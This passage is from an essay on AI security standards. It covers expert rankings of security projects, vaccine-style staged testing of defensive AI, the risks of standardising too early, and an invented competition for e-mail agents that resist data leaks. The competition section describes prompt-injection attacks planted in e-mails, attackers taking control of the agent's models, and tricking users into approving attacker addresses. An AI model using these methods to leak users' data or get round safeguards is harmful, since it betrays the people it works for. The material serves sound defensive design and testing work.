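They then converted the importance scores from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, and calculated

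cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

Standards scored 32.5 for importance and 0.54 for cost-effectiveness. An online hub for security resources had the highest cost-effectiveness score, 2.29, but scored only 8.75 for importance. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives about 60 for standards and 4 for the hub, so the hub ranked first because it was easy and few people were working on it. Standards came eighth on the raw scores. The published list omits auditing protocols, which scored higher but already appeared among the most important projects.

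A single expert can also change a project's importance ranking substantially, because a 5 counts for 100 and a 4 for only 10. If all 14 scored standards, one person's change from 4 to 5 would have raised the average by about 6.4 points, enough to put standards sixth. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small, that they recruited through professional networks, and that the conversion may amplify extreme scores. Several of them, including the lead author, work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and audits and could profit from more standards. They disclosed this, and RAND, the research organisation that co-produced the agenda, had independent reviewers look for bias. The ranking therefore suggests that informed people consider standards useful and difficult, but it is too imprecise to establish exactly where standards rank among the projects.

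Gekker and colleagues' advice on how to write standards is more useful here. They want measurable requirements, such as how quickly a monitor detects an attack and how often it raises a false alarm, instead of an instruction to protect a model "adequately". They suggest mapping each security objective to each component, from hardware to data, and having industry groups check the map against real systems. They also propose standards for monitoring an agent's working memory, where an attack may be spread over many messages. Their separate proposal for red-teaming specifications ranked second on cost-effectiveness. Better specifications would help the people who run attacks, but the proposals for standards don't include a public competition to choose a defence.

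### Testing defences like vaccines

An older proposal comes closer to a competition. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us about the Development of More Resilient AI for Cybersecurity* (Begoli, Bridges and colleagues, 2021) calls for governments to require staged public testing, modelled on vaccine trials. It covers only AI tools that defend computer networks, for example by detecting malware.

| Phase | What testers do |
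|---|---|
| 1. Design | Experts review the method and run small tests |
| 2. Laboratory | Testers try the tool on malicious and harmless software, and on known attacks against AI |
| 3. Realistic trial | Testers run it at scale in conditions like those of a working network |
| 4. Monitored use | Customers use it while someone watches for failures and can recall it |

The team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had already done something like the first two phases for the US Navy. The researchers had met with a few dozen companies and found that salesmanship obscured the products' technical merits, which was one reason to test them. In one contest they ran malware detectors on 100,000 files, and in another they launched hundreds of attack campaigns against a simulated network. They had not yet completed a trial on a real network, where they proposed using deliberately undefended computers as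 the equivalent of a placebo.

Begoli and colleagues also imagined a permanent public test that would automatically evaluate any tool anyone submitted. The government would act as an honest broker, update the test and perhaps release old data. They compared this with the public vetting of cryptography, which protects most transactions even though nobody can prove that its algorithms have no undiscovered flaws.

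Unlike the AES competition, their plan would have the government protect entrants' intellectual property. Outsiders might learn a tool's score without learning how it works, so they would have less chance of designing an adaptive attack. The medical comparison has a similar weakness, because a virus may evolve to escape a vaccine but can't study the trial results for gaps as a human attacker can. The researchers partly allow for this by adding hired attackers and tests designed to fool AI.

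Phase 4 may be the most valuable part for AI systems generally. Doctors keep monitoring a vaccine after it is approved, and regulators can withdraw it, whereas the AES competition ended when NIST chose Rijndael. But Begoli and colleagues admit that recalling a security product is hard. Customers may have long contracts or not want to abandon a product they have paid for, and vendors might innovate less if a recall could ruin them.

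### Whether it is too early

The strongest reason to wait is that a standard can make people trust a product more than they should. More than 50 products containing the faulty Dual_EC_DRBG generator passed validation, and their buyers had little reason to doubt them. An AI certificate could mislead buyers in the same way if they took "passed the 2026 attack set" to mean "secure". They might then give an agent access to records or money they would otherwise have withheld.

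A standard can also lock in a defence while attackers keep improving. This is a bigger problem for AI than for ciphers, according to a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist who co-wrote the taxonomy. He built on Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems to argue that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. NIST presents the proof as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

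The proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how much work it takes to find one. A cipher also has an input that always defeats it, namely the right key, and people trust AES because finding the key would take too much computation. Vassilev accepts that developers can make attacks harder. He also says that some prompt could defeat any defensive infrastructure around an AI system. That seems too broad, because if ordinary software blocks a payment, a clever prompt can mislead the model but can't change the software unless the software has a bug.

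Developers may also be tempted to optimise for the test, as they could with the attacks from Gray Swan's contests. Renewing the attacks reduces this problem but makes results from different years harder to compare, because a lower score may mean a worse product or a harder test.

Companies are already using AI systems without waiting for good standards. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 66 per cent of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37 per cent had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. Without a shared standard, every hospital and bank has to work out its own test, and many will do it badly. *Agent Security RFI*, one of the responses to CAISI's January request, warns that without mature security frameworks, adoption of agents could stall from excessive caution or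 go ahead unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction.

Delay also does harm that is hard to reverse. Once millions of products depend on an insecure design, replacing it takes years, as happened with TLS 1.0. But a poor standard is just as hard to remove as a poor product, so the same history is also a reason to choose carefully.

These arguments apply more strongly to some parts of a standard than to others. Standardising a specific filter in 2026 would be a mistake, since no filter has survived years of serious attack. A reporting format is much less likely to lock users into a bad choice, and buyers could use one now. Test methods are also worth standardising early if each attack set has an expiry date and the certificate lists what the testers didn't try. An architecture could be ready for a competition when its security claim is narrow enough for a program to check.

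### An illustration: e-mail agents that can't leak

In this invented example, an agency invites submissions of e-mail agents that never send data to an address the user hasn't approved. The candidates and their scores are also invented, to show what such a competition would involve.

The claim is that the agent sends nothing to an address the user has not approved. An address counts as approved if it is on the user's list, the user types it in a request, or the user confirms it when the agent asks. Because sending anything to another address breaks the claim, the referee doesn't have to recognise stolen data, which an attacker could disguise. Opening a link or loading a remote picture also counts as sending, because either can carry information out. To prevent an agent from winning by doing nothing, agents must complete at least 70 per cent of a set of ordinary office tasks and may ask for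 confirmation no more than 15 times per 100 tasks.

**Access.** Every entrant builds on the same open-weight model and publishes all its code, instructions and policies, so attackers can study and run everything on their own computers. In an official attempt, attackers may put up to 20 e-mails in a simulated user's mailbox. The simulated user confirms only addresses that the task requires.

**The attack period.** Attacks run in two year-long rounds, with six weeks between them for repairs. Before each cut, the organisers also spend $100,000 per candidate on attacks by AI models, about what the attack on HAWK cost. Attackers may publish as soon as the organisers confirm a result, since nobody is using the agents yet.

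Attackers upload each attack to an isolated server, which runs it 3,000 times in fresh mailboxes and records everything that leaves the machine. A single forbidden message counts as a break. An attack that works on average once in 1,000 runs has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, because 1 − 0.999^3000 is about 0.95. If the fault is a programming error, the designers may fix it between rounds. If the agent followed its specification and still leaked, the candidate is eliminated.

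To measure a security margin, the organisers also give attackers more power than a real one would have. They let the attacker dictate every word written by the model that reads the mail, and then every word written by any model in the agent. This does some of the work of a reduced-round attack, because it shows how much of the design can fail before the claim does. Three candidates might do as follows:

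| Candidate | Tasks completed | Confirmations per 100 tasks | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter that looks for suspicious instructions | 92% | 1 | Broken by ordinary e-mails |
| Software that tracks where each address came from | 80% | 9 | Survives control of the mail-reading model, but not of all models |
| A gate that asks about every address not on the list | 88% | 35 | Survives control of all models |

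The filter is eliminated because it leaked. The gate is the most secure design, but it asks for confirmation too often, so the jury chooses the tracking software. The most cautious design loses on convenience, as Serpent did to Rijndael. Because the limit of 15 confirmations decides the result, the agency has to publish it in the call for submissions and let people argue about it before anyone submits a design.

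**Retirement.** The standard expires after three years unless the agency renews it, and a bounty for new attacks stays open throughout. If someone breaks the design, the agency suspends the standard within 30 days, and sellers may no longer advertise that their products meet it. Vendors may replace the language model without a new competition, provided the new version passes the task test and an attacker who controls the mail-reading model still can't make the agent leak information. A vendor whose security depended on the model would need a new competition for every new version.

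The user's approval is the weakest step, because real people will sometimes approve a wrong address, which the simulated user never does. Suppose an attacker's e-mail leads the agent to ask whether it may write to an address that looks like a colleague's, and the user wrongly agrees 2 per cent of the time. After 50 such requests, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. The claim about the agent still holds after such a mistake, because the user approved the address, but the data has gone to the attacker.

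The organisers could test this with volunteers, though people who know they are in a security trial are likely to be more careful than they would be on a busy afternoon at work. The agency could also forbid the agent to ask about any address it found only in a stranger's e-mail. That would stop this attack, but the agent could no longer reply to a new customer who asked for the answer to be sent to a different address.
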